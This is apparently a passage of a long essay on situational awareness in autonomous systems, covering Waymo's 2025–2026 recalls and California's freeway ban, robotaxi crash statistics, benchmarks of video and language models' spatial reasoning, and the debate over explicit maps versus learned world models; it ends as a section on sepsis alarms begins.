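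Neither system had to be certain to act safely. The robotaxi could have weighted the penalty for each outcome by its probability, as ACAS X does. Suppose staying put in a traffic lane has a penalty of 1, and pulling over has a penalty of 0 if the road beneath the car is clear and 1,000 if a person is there. Staying put is then better whenever the chance of a person underneath is greater than one in a thousand. Cruise had reason to penalize staying put, because San Francisco officials had complained about its cars obstructing traffic and emergency crews, but a few minutes' obstruction matters little after a collision with a pedestrian.

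In about a second, Uber's software switched several times between classifying the object ahead as a vehicle and as something else. Each time, it predicted either that the object would stay where it was or that it would keep to the next lane. The car could have eased off the accelerator until the classification settled, which would have delayed the test drive by only a few seconds.

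## Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest fleet of driverless taxis in the United States. Five recalls it filed with NHTSA between December 2025 and November 2026 describe situations its cars misread. The recalled cars seldom need to go to a garage, because Waymo owns them all and updates their software remotely, sometimes before it files the recall.

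Waymo's recall filings are short and written by the company itself. They identify the kind of error but do not include second-by-second estimates like those investigators published after the Tempe and Cruise collisions.

| Filed | Subject | Cars | What the cars did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | School buses (25E084) | 3,067 | Drove on while the bus was still signalling them to stop | A correct reading of what the bus was doing |
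| 6 May 2026 | Floods (26E026) | 3,791 | Slowed for possibly impassable water but did not stop | The depth of the water, or enough caution about not knowing it |
| 12 June 2026 | Construction zones (26E035) | 3,871 | Entered closed work zones on freeways | Recognition of the zone, or the right priority for it |
| 19 November 2026 | Closed lanes (26E086) | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | Recognition and avoidance of the closed lane |
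| 19 November 2026 | Officers directing traffic | 4,488 | Stopped following an officer's directions after losing sight of the officer | Memory of the officer |

### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended, and stay stopped until those signals end. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped, or were stopping, and then drove on too early.

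The fault came from two features that interacted badly. Waymo had long programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, so the car drove on to clear the road.

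The cars detected the bus and began to yield to it, so they achieved Endsley's first level, perception. They failed at the second, comprehension, because they treated a bus that had stopped for children, with its stop arm out, as if it were waiting for someone to move. The rule about priority vehicles had not caused this problem before, but it became dangerous when engineers changed the predictions it used. The Hakuto-R lander's rejection rule similarly became dangerous when ispace changed the landing site.

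Waymo's staff found the first known case in their own monitoring, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus on 22 September and then passed it. In October engineers traced a rise in such events to the new release, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. The correction reached the last car on 17 November. By then the company had received 12 traffic citations for the behaviour, which had caused no collisions.

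NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes the incident that started its investigation. A Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus, passed close to students getting off, turned left across the front of the bus and drove past the stop arm on the other side. In Austin, Texas, the school district had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, according to The Robot Report. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo told the district that it had updated the software to solve the problem.

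Waymo says the correction stops a car from treating not blocking a school bus as more important than staying stopped for it. In the filing, Waymo also mentions other improvements around school buses, but it doesn't claim that the cars now correctly predict what a bus is about to do. A car with the new priorities could in principle still misread a bus and pass it for some other reason.

*Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) reported that Waymo believed the November updates had meaningfully improved performance. A year later, on 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether the earlier remedy was good enough. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had counted took place after Waymo finished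 the update.

The fact that most incidents came after the update is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months when Waymo finished replacing it, and almost a year had passed since. If there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next nine months of school, 60% would have come after the update, even though the monthly rate had fallen by two-thirds. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the actual total is not public, so outsiders cannot calculate the real rates. Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March is also hard to assess, since that period includes the summer holidays and a citation requires someone to report the car. The query does establish that the remedy did not end the behaviour.

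### Floods

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect is that a car may slow but not stop for such water on faster roads. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the cars may have had this defect for four years.

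The system detected the water correctly, but cameras and lidar mostly measure the surface of muddy water, and a deep flood can have the same surface as a shallow one. A well-maintained belief state would keep assigning probability to both possibilities.

Slowing down is a good response to many kinds of doubt because it gives the car time to collect more information. It helps less on a flooded road, where the car may not be able to measure the depth until it is in the water. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the water is deep enough to make the car lose control, which has a penalty of 200, while turning back has a penalty of 1. Driving on has an average penalty of 10, so the car should turn back. Driving on slowly is better only if the lower speed greatly reduces the chance of losing control or the penalty for it.

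It is unclear from the filing which part of this went wrong. The car may have greatly underestimated the chance of deep water, which would be a failure of comprehension, or it may have estimated the chance well and still chosen badly, which Endsley would call a failure of decision. Waymo needs to know which it was, because better sensors would do little to fix a failure of decision.

### Freeway construction zones

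Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 13 cases in which the company's cars drove into places where people were, or could have been, working on the road.

Six incidents happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. The cars did not recognise freeway ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put measures in place, including better awareness of closures.

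The other seven all happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when the cars drove between the cones that closed off the neighbouring lane. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway. In the second case, a car may have recognised the closure and crossed into it anyway. Waymo doesn't say how many cars each cause applies to.

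Traffic cones show how a car can recognise objects without understanding a scene. A car can drive around a single cone, but a row of cones marks a line that traffic must not cross, even though the gaps are often wide enough for a car. A program that located every cone to the centimetre but did not recognise the line would treat each gap as open road.

More worryingly, the cars could continue at speed after entering a construction zone. Cones along the edge of a lane, machinery in it and the absence of other traffic all suggest that the lane is closed. A human driver who had entered by mistake would probably notice within seconds. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, describes a couple in San Francisco whose robotaxi sped through a construction zone in May with police in pursuit.

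Waymo stopped using freeways again. According to SFist (2026), the suspension covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. New software began to reach the cars on 16 June, and freeway trips resumed from 25 June. The software improves recognition of construction zones and ranks them higher against other hazards, which addresses both stated causes. It also makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in such a zone. This last change is perhaps the most valuable, because the car can respond to a 20% chance that it has made a mistake instead of waiting until it is certain.

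### November 2026

The problem with closed lanes recurred in the autumn, when Waymo counted eight events between 1 October and 6 November, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, highlighted an incident on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. On 6 November Waymo updated its software so that the cars would encounter closed lanes less often. Three days later, another three cars drove into freeway lanes marked as closed with cones.

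On 6 November a Waymo car also tried to pass a California Highway Patrol traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic so that someone can clear debris or an accident further on. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, and an officer swerved in front of it. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that his first traffic break confused him too, but that he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol cars.

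Probably no object in that scene was hard to recognise, but the police were using the movement of their patrol cars to instruct everyone behind them to stay back. A driver who misses that instruction sees a slow vehicle with a gap beside it, which would be reasonable to overtake in ordinary traffic. The mistake also affects projection, because a driver who understands why the police are holding traffic back expects people or wreckage on the road ahead, even with nothing in sight.

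The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways effective 11 November, and the ban became public on 17 November. The Associated Press, in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), quotes the department as finding an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, adds that the department found that the incursions had continued despite the earlier corrective actions. The ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the underlying faults, and the DMV has given no end date.

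Waymo then took its driverless cars off freeways everywhere else, though trips on ordinary streets continued. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas where the cars had been using freeways: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* quotes the company as calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". This is hard to accept after seven cars made much the same mistake on one day in May and eleven more entered closed lanes in about six weeks of the autumn. Waymo's point that nobody was hurt in the closed lanes is more convincing.

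### An officer hidden from view

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. One covers closed freeway lanes and had no final remedy at the time. The other concerns police officers and other emergency staff who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the software for the second recall by 6 November.

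The car had understood the officer's hand signal to stop, so its perception and comprehension were good enough at first. It lacked the kind of memory that lets a driver allow for two children who have walked behind a bus, or keep obeying a signal when a lorry passes in front of the person who gave it.

The belief state handles this easily in principle. Suppose an officer directing traffic stays at a junction for half an hour on average, and a lorry hides her for five seconds. The chance that she has left by then is about 5 in 1,800, or 0.3%, so the dynamics model would assign a 99.7% probability that her instruction still applies. A program that works out who is in charge of the junction afresh from each camera image would put that probability at zero while she was hidden.

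A robotaxi could also make the opposite mistake and follow a gesture it should ignore. Hogan asks what it should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. A car that remembered every gesture for longer would be more likely to make this mistake.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in the middle of streets, adding to the traffic jams. The company suspended its service that evening.

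A few days later, Waymo explained in a blog post that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the blackout. But a car sometimes sent a request for remote staff to confirm that it had identified the junction correctly. The blackout caused so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, and the cars waited where they were.

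On a normal day the check costs very little. If 40 people each need 30 seconds to answer a request, they can clear 80 a minute. But if 400 cars ask within the same minute, the last one blocks a junction for five minutes. (These numbers are invented, since Waymo published neither the size of its staff nor the length of the queue.)

It was reasonable for a car to request confirmation at a single dark traffic light on a working street, since its camera could have missed something. But the fleet as a whole had encountered hundreds of dark lights in one city, and the obvious explanation was a power cut. After the first few there was little left to confirm, yet each car still requested confirmation for its own junction. Waymo's remedy was to send the cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation.

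### Where the missing awareness comes from

Software updates are meant to give the car the understanding it lacked. They are the only remedy that works in places nobody has warned the fleet about, but engineers have to find the right cause first. The results have been mixed. The June update plausibly addressed both stated causes of the May events, but by October cars were entering closed lanes again.

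A map can supply information that a car would otherwise have to work out from its sensors. The Phoenix closures were planned in advance, so information about them existed before any car reached the ramp. Waymo now tries harder to identify planned construction zones and keep its cars away from them. This depends on Waymo receiving accurate information. If a crew starts a night early or closes a different lane, the map is wrong, and a car that relies on it is more likely to misread the cones.

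After the flood, Waymo had no better way to judge water depth, so it restricted the cars' operational design domain. Starting the same day, it used weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. NHTSA recorded this as an interim remedy, with the final one still under development.

The car can't tell whether the water ahead is too deep, but such a limit lets people with a weather forecast make the easier judgment that the road might flood. A lot of driving is cancelled unnecessarily as a result, because most roads that might flood stay dry. Somebody also has to be able to recognise in time where the limit applies, which is easier with a fixed freeway than with the edge of a moving thunderstorm. Two weeks after the flood recall, SFist reports, Waymo went from avoiding certain roads to suspending its whole service in Atlanta,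 San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and problems with cars driving into flooded areas.

Restricting the domain is a legitimate remedy that a cautious operator should use freely, but it doesn't make the car any more aware. The restriction doesn't protect a car that leaves its domain without detecting it, as the Phoenix cars did when they drove past the closure signs. It also limits what Waymo can learn, because a car that never encounters cones at 60 mph produces no evidence about whether it can handle them. Potter reports that Waymo partly avoids this problem by continuing to test on freeways with trained drivers at the wheel.

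With remote assistance, a car relies on a person's understanding of its situation. The June remedy made remote staff better able to help a car that has entered a construction zone. But such help usually starts with a request, and nothing prompts the car to send one if it hasn't recognised the zone. The blackout showed that there can be too few staff when the whole fleet needs help at once. Remote staff can also make mistakes. In its letter about school buses, NHTSA asked Waymo what criteria the remote staff and the software use to decide that a car may pass a stopped bus.

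Remote assistance can prevent the kind of second mistake that the Cruise robotaxi made. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to the NTSB, a remote assistance agent in Michigan called emergency services before directing the car to the kerb, where it stayed until police came. The child reported minor injuries. Both the NTSB and NHTSA opened investigations.

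California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes state rules that let emergency officials mark out an area electronically and order a company's cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. Companies must also answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds. The orders should help at a fire or flood that lasts for hours. They would have helped less on Interstate 280, because a car doing 60 mph covers two miles in two minutes, and a traffic break may be over before anyone has drawn the boundary.

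### The crash record

Waymo reports that its driverless cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes that injure anyone. Potter and Rivers both cite the 95% figure from the company's 2026 data. Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Waymo also claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, a reduction of about 92%.

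Waymo's researchers describe the method in a study of 56.7 million driverless miles (Kusano et al., *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025). They calculate Waymo's crash rate by dividing the number of crashes it must report to NHTSA by the miles its cars drove with nobody at the wheel. For the human rate, they use police crash reports and traffic estimates from the same cities. They weight that rate towards the districts where the robotaxis drive most, and raise it to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police.

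The second correction favors Waymo because it raises the human rate. If the 82% reduction uses the same correction, removing it would lower the human rate to 68% of its corrected value. Waymo's rate, which is 18% of the corrected human rate, would then be 0.18 / 0.68 = 26% of the uncorrected one, a reduction of about 74%. An error in this correction alone could therefore shrink Waymo's advantage but not remove it.

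Critics also point out that Waymo employees made the comparison, though the crash reports behind it are public. They add that the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so a robotaxi could beat it without being safer than a sober person in a new car. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, addressed part of this second objection by comparing insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. It found about 90% fewer injury claims against Waymo than against people driving recent models, but it didn't separate out the sober drivers.

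Deaths are much harder to compare. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a fleet as dangerous as they are would have a 5% chance (e⁻³) of driving 300 million miles without one. Even a fleet with no fatal crashes would therefore have to drive about 300 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. Koopman has made this objection to Waymo's claims for years. It is somewhat weaker now that Waymo has driven more miles, but a new software release or a new kind of road makes it harder to justify counting old miles together with new ones.

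The freeway problem is one example. The 2025 study covers only ordinary streets, because Waymo wasn't yet carrying the public on freeways, so it provides no evidence about how the cars handle traffic cones at 60 mph.

### How a low crash rate and repeated misreadings fit together

A crash rate is an average over all the miles a fleet drives, so a dangerous fault may hardly change it if the fault appears only in rare situations, such as at a stopped school bus or a closed lane. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and robotaxis have 0.72, which is 82% fewer. If the robotaxis also illegally passed a school bus once every million miles, and one pass in a hundred injured a child, their rate would rise by 0.01 and the reduction would fall from 82% to 81.75%. A fleet that drives 200 million miles a year would injure two children a year this way.

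Most misreadings also end without harm, partly through luck, as when no child happens to be crossing, and partly through design. Waymo stresses in the school-bus filing that cars passing the bus could still detect and avoid people. A car can misread a scene completely and still brake for whatever steps in front of it, which probably explains much of the good record. But a car that has misread the scene may be going too fast to stop in time when a child appears.

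By Dietterich's definition, many of these events were near misses. Some would have ended much worse if a road worker had been standing a few metres to one side. A crash rate counts such an event the same as an uneventful mile, but an organisation preoccupied with failure would treat it as a warning. Waymo did so in part, since its own monitoring found the first school-bus case before any citation. Its remedies were less successful, as its cars were still passing buses after one remedy and entering closed lanes after three.

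Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue in their 2024 paper *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that a safe driverless car must do more than keep total harm low. It must also obey the law and enforce its own operating limits, because no human driver is there to do it. On that view, the DMV could accept Waymo's crash figures in full and still be right to ban the cars from freeways, because the figures describe the average mile and the ban concerns one situation in which the cars kept endangering the same group of people.

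Waymo cars that run the same software also tend to make the same mistakes. If one car misses a closure sign that most human drivers would see, the next will probably miss it too, as five did on one day in Phoenix. Shared software also allows a correction to reach thousands of cars within two weeks, faster than any campaign has ever retrained human drivers. But each release can change how the cars drive. Crash statistics from before August 2025 could not have warned anyone about cars driving past stopped school buses, because the release that caused this did not yet exist.

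## Tests of situational awareness in video and language models

Waymo's recalls describe situations that its cars misread on the road. Researchers can look for similar errors in the laboratory by showing a model a video and asking it about the scene. In 2026 several groups did this with multimodal models, which take in images or video as well as text and answer in words. The best of these models recognise moving objects nearly as well as people do, but they are much worse at working out where the observer is, how she has moved and which objects matter to her.

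### Where the observer is and how she got there

*SAW-BENCH* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 786 videos that people had filmed with smart glasses in everyday places such as classrooms, homes and car parks. The 2,071 multiple-choice questions concern the wearer's position and movement, whereas most earlier tests dealt with how objects relate to each other. Two graduate students answered the same questions from the same silent videos, with no time limit. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored highest of the 23 models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

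| Task | What the model has to work out | People | Gemini 3 Flash | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-localisation | Whether the wearer is in a corner, at the side or near the centre of a space | 94.0 | 48.5 | 34.0 |
| Relative direction | Where the starting point lies, as seen from the end of the walk | 89.4 | 41.1 | 25.9 |
| Route shape | Whether the path was straight, a zigzag or some other shape | 97.6 | 64.8 | 21.4 |
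| Reverse route plan | Which movements lead back to the start | 93.0 | 61.6 | 27.5 |
| Spatial memory | Which object changed between an earlier and a later view of a place | 88.5 | 66.0 | 28.0 |
| Spatial affordance | Whether an action is possible, such as touching a microwave without leaning | 79.0 | 71.0 | 56.2 |
| All questions | | 91.6 | 53.9 | 27.5 |

Questions about relative direction make up 40% of the test and account for about half of the 38-point gap between people and Gemini. The gap is smallest for spatial affordance, but guessing gets more than half of those questions right, and people missed a fifth of them. Some of these questions may be hard to judge from video.

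GPT-5.2 scored 31% without seeing the videos and 31% when given a written description of each one. A description can mention the desk, the door and the microwave without indicating where the wearer is in relation to them.

### Mistaking a turn of the head for a change of direction

Some of the videos show a person walking in a straight line while looking left and right. Gemini 3 Flash called this path a zigzag in 60% of cases, and Qwen3-VL 235B did so in 53%. Both models detected the camera turning but mistook these turns for changes in walking direction.

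The images contain enough information to tell a head turn from a sideways step. If the wearer turns her head by 10 degrees, everything in view shifts by about 10 degrees, however far away it is. If she steps one metre to the side, a chair two metres in front of her shifts by 27 degrees and a building 50 metres away shifts by only one degree.

A mistake about a turn also carries into every later estimate. If someone walks ten metres, turns left and walks another ten, her starting point is behind her and to the left. If she overlooks the turn, she will place it directly behind her. Gemini's score on relative direction fell from 73% on straight paths to 71% with one turn and 41% with two. People's scores fell from 100% to 90%.

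Qwen3-VL 235B got 90% of the straight paths right but only 9% of those with one turn, far below chance. A model that usually answers "directly behind" whatever the path would show the same pattern, so the 90% score is weak evidence that Qwen3-VL tracked the wearer at all.

In the spatial memory videos, models often treated an object as though it no longer existed once it left the camera's view. A bus driver who made this error would forget children who had walked round the front of the bus. The models also inferred that an object first seen late in a video had not been there earlier.

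*EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a related confusion between the observer and other people. In one picture, the viewer stands behind home plate at a baseball game, where the umpire would be. Asked what to do next from that position, Qwen3.5 chose to hold the bat ready, which is what the visible batter was doing. GPT-5.4 answered 66% of such questions correctly, compared with 94.5% for a person. The model scored 94% when the right response was passive, such as watching, but 51% when the right response was to act.

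### Which objects matter

The SAW-Bench scores are already old. In April 2026 the leaderboard on the *SAW-Bench* website still listed no model newer than those in the paper. A test from November 2026 includes newer models. It covers some of the same errors and also tests whether a model can tell what an object means for the wearer.

In *EGOPASS-BENCH*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) pair 2,201 questions with 284 clips, mostly two to three seconds long, of people walking along streets and through parks. They cite Endsley's three levels as one basis for their five tasks. An object counts as relevant if it could plausibly collide with the camera wearer or leave her too little room within two seconds, or if she has to start adjusting her path within that time. A parked van can therefore be relevant, and a speeding cyclist on a separate path can be irrelevant.

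| Task | People | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Without the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the wearer moving? | 89.9 | 86.1 | 66.7 | 49.8 |
| Is it the head or the path that turns, and which way? | 83.3 | 43.9 | 45.8 | 8.5 |
| Is a named object moving? | 94.1 | 91.3 | 87.3 | 78.4 |
| Does a named object affect her passage, and is its effect growing? | 79.9 | 49.5 | 48.0 | 37.5 |
| Which objects affect her passage? | 79.5 | 55.7 | 52.1 | 36.8 |

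The last column gives GPT-5.6 Sol's score when it sees only the text of the question, except in the bottom row, which gives the score for always answering that nothing is relevant.

GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, is nearly as good as people at telling whether the wearer is moving, but only about half as good at telling whether the wearer has turned their head or changed direction. Newer models can sometimes make this distinction. In a worked example in *HumanPhys* (2026), GPT-6 Sol correctly identified that the edges of the wall and table had rotated rather than shifted, and inferred that the head had tilted.

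Wang and colleagues emphasise a comparison on 394 pairs of questions about the same objects. Astra correctly identified how the object was moving in 91% of them, but how its effect on the wearer's passage changed in only 67%. This overstates the contrast, because the motion questions are easy to guess. A question about a hedge or a parked car, for example, may reveal that the object is still. Adding the images raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by about the same amount on both kinds of question, 8 points on motion and 9 on passage. The comparison with people shows the contrast more convincingly, as Astra trails them by 3 points on motion and 30 on passage.

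In one clip, a pedestrian comes closer but steps to the left, which opens a path for the wearer. Six of the eight models that worked from still frames wrongly answered that the pedestrian now needed more attention. Astra made this mistake in 112 of the 181 cases in which an obstacle's effect had eased. It seems to rely on a rule that nearer means more dangerous, which often works but ignores where both people are heading.

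The models did worst on the 72 questions that could not be answered from the footage, for instance because something hid the object. The right answer to these was "insufficient evidence". Nine of the 14 tested configurations got none of them right, and the best got eight. A safe system needs to recognize when it lacks evidence so that it can slow down or look again.

### Remembering what happened

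*EgoProbe* (Pang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested memory by revealing each question only after the relevant footage had passed. The delay ranged from half a minute to nearly six days. For example, someone puts a phone in a hall cabinet, opens a parcel, and later leaves the phone on a kitchen counter and then on a desk. The model has to say where the phone was before the person opened the parcel, and the wrong options include places it was at other times.

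GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score on questions where no similar events could be confused with the right one, 55%, compared with 25% for guessing. Models built to process video as it arrives scored between 28% and 40% when the event had happened more than 12 hours earlier. When there were at least three similar events, these models usually picked a detail from the wrong one.

Pang and colleagues also asked pairs of questions, such as whether the wearer had put her phone down and where she had put it. One model, VST, got 95% of the first questions right but only 34% of the pairs. The researchers interpret this gap as the model recalling an event without its details. However, the right answer to the first question was always yes, so a model that tends to answer yes would produce the same result.

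GPT-5.6 Sol also had an easier task than the streaming models. It received the question together with frames sampled from the whole recording, whereas the streaming models had to select what to keep before the question came. A robot on a ward or in a factory also has to select what to keep before it is asked about it.

### What the scores leave out

These tests give little direct evidence about machines such as robotaxis. A car measures its turns with gyroscopes and wheel sensors, so it would not mistake camera movement for a change of route, as a model with only video does. In most of the tests, the models also received only two frames per second, which can miss much of a quick head turn.

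Answering questions about a video clip is easier than operating continuously. A clip has a beginning and an end, someone chose it because it contains something worth asking about, and a wrong answer doesn't affect what happens next. In continuous operation, a system that misjudges a turn has to continue from its mistake. However, it can move or look again to resolve uncertainty, which a model watching a recording cannot do.

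A question that names an object gives the model part of the awareness being tested. "Is the cyclist on the left getting in your way?" reveals that there is a cyclist, that she is on the left and that she may matter. Wang and colleagues measured how much this helps in 152 comparisons where the named object was the only relevant one in the scene. Astra judged 56 of these objects correctly when the question named them. When it had to find the relevant objects itself, it gave a completely correct answer in only 34 of those 56 cases, and in eight it left the object out. Even then, it was instructed to look for things that affect passage, a prompt that drivers don't get on the road.

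The answer keys can also be wrong. *ReSTI* (2026) checked an older test, STI-Bench, against its source data. The questions asked how far a camera had turned. For indoor scenes, the reference answers instead measured an angle in a vertical plane, which mixes in the camera's tilt, so a model that answered correctly would have lost marks.

Even a perfect score on SAW-Bench would not show high reliability. Answering all 2,071 questions correctly would establish with 95% confidence only that a model's error rate on similar questions is below about 0.14%, or one in 700.

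### Freezing the simulation

Endsley developed a more demanding method for human operators, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). An operator works in a simulator, such as an air traffic control console. The examiner stops the simulation at an unpredictable moment and blanks the screens. The operator then answers questions at all three levels: where the aircraft are, which of them are in conflict, and where they will be in a few minutes. The examiner compares her answers with the simulator's record and restarts the exercise.

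*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) contrasts this with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), in which operators rate themselves after the task. The score is U − (D − S), where U is how well they think they understood the situation, D is how much attention it demanded and S is how much attention they had available. SART is quicker, but an operator who has overlooked an aircraft has no reason to lower her rating. The same problem applies to a model that reports confidence in its own understanding.

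According to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), *SA-Bench* tests language models on Endsley's three levels of situational awareness: perception, comprehension and projection. The survey also describes SAD, which uses more than 13,000 questions to test the other kind of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself.

A freeze test for an AI system would let it drive, fly or monitor patients in a simulator for hours, then stop the simulation without warning and cut off the system's sensors. The examiner would first ask for an open-ended account of what matters, then ask specific questions, including some about things now out of sight. *EgoOmniWorld* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) already applies one necessary safeguard. When it asks for a prediction, it gives the model only the footage from before the decision in question.

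The system should answer with probabilities, so that the test rewards justified doubt. One common penalty is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false). If a cyclist is behind a van, a system that gave this a 10% chance gets a penalty of 0.81, and one that gave it 40% gets 0.36. The examiner could also plant a fault, such as a stuck altitude sensor, and measure how long the system takes to suspect it.

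Questioning people during an exercise can distort the rest of it, because an operator who has just answered a question about a certain aircraft will watch that aircraft more closely. With software, an examiner can avoid this by copying the system's state, questioning the copy and letting the original continue. But a model's answers may not reflect the information that controls its actions, so the examiner has to compare them with what the original does next or, if the system has an explicit belief state, read that state directly.

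### Explicit representations or learned world models

Researchers disagree about how to close the gap. Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, argues that learned perception has to feed an explicit store of knowledge about the world, the system's own condition, its goals and the rules that apply. In the design he proposes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), a perception module checks each new observation against that store. If a pedestrian appears in an implausible place, the module tries to resolve the conflict or raises an alert. A function he calls "situation awareness" then works out what the scene means for the system's goals and what could follow from each action.

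The opposing view is that a network can learn all this by predicting what happens next. Some developers expect reasoning to emerge from larger models and more data. Others build world models, which learn to represent how a scene changes over time and in response to actions. The best-known proposal is Yann LeCun's Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, which predicts the important features of a scene instead of every pixel.

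Sifakis argues that prediction is necessary but not sufficient, since a forecast doesn't determine which goal should come first or which action is acceptable. That is true, but in Endsley's terms those are decisions, and a system can be fully aware of a situation without knowing what to do about it. Sifakis's consistency checks are more relevant to awareness, but they carry a known risk of rejecting correct data. The Hakuto-R lander did this when it checked its altitude readings against an explicit estimate. Sifakis's article proposes a design but does not test it.

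*Spatial Harness* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best experimental support for his side. Its program uses learned vision models to estimate the positions of objects and cameras from a set of photographs. It then places labelled cylinders at those positions in a physics engine, a program that simulates objects in space. A multimodal model answers questions by writing code that moves a virtual camera, measures distances and shows the new view. On MindCube, a test of reasoning from several viewpoints, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 53% to 71%.

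The model also received the true positions, to separate errors in the map from errors in using it. With this true map, it scored 72% without the engine and 98% with it, so an accurate map is not enough if the model has to imagine the turns. With the engine and an estimated map, it scored 71%, so most of the remaining errors came from building the map, which is the learned part. Kimi K2.5, a stronger model, gained only 13 points from the engine with the true map, which suggests that better models need this help less.

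*S-Mind* (2026), a model trained to handle the geometry of several views internally, has the strongest result for learned representations. It has 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and averaged 74.0% on four spatial tests, level with Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 73.6%. It needs no outside tools, while a rival agent built on the same base model called that model almost eight times and its tools almost five times per question. This shows that a network can learn much of the geometry without an explicit map. The result is poor evidence that scale is needed, because a small model with the right training matched much larger ones.

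Training on more first-person footage doesn't necessarily help. When Jung and colleagues further trained five models on an existing collection of such footage, all five got worse at choosing the observer's own action. Training on examples of that specific task improved them, though not to the human level.

*WorldMind* (2026) describes a model that simulates changes of viewpoint in its learned representation before it answers. Other learned world models generate video in response to movement commands, which makes their memory easy to test. *WorldMemBench* (2026) sends the camera round a square, or turns it away and back, to check whether the same place is still there. *SceneMemBench* (2026) found that six such models reproduced a familiar scene better after the camera travelled away and returned than after it turned away and back, perhaps because a turn removes more of the scene from view.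 In *LongWM-Bench* (2026), all eleven models followed combined commands, such as forward and right together, less accurately than single ones. DreamX-World's accuracy, for example, fell from 90% to 81%.

Where errors can kill, an explicit map is useful because an engineer can inspect it and tell whether a mistake came from the map or from the reasoning. This is harder with a network that holds both in the same parameters. But a person or program must still decide what goes on the map. Cao and colleagues' program takes the list of objects from the question, and its scenes are static. Sifakis acknowledges the same difficulty with searching a structured store of knowledge, because a system can't make a precise query until it has worked out what matters.

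## Sepsis alarms in hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients by their risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it after its release in 2018. It uses only each patient's electronic record, so it does not account for the rest of the hospital, such as who is in the other beds or what the staff already suspect. Both omissions caused problems.

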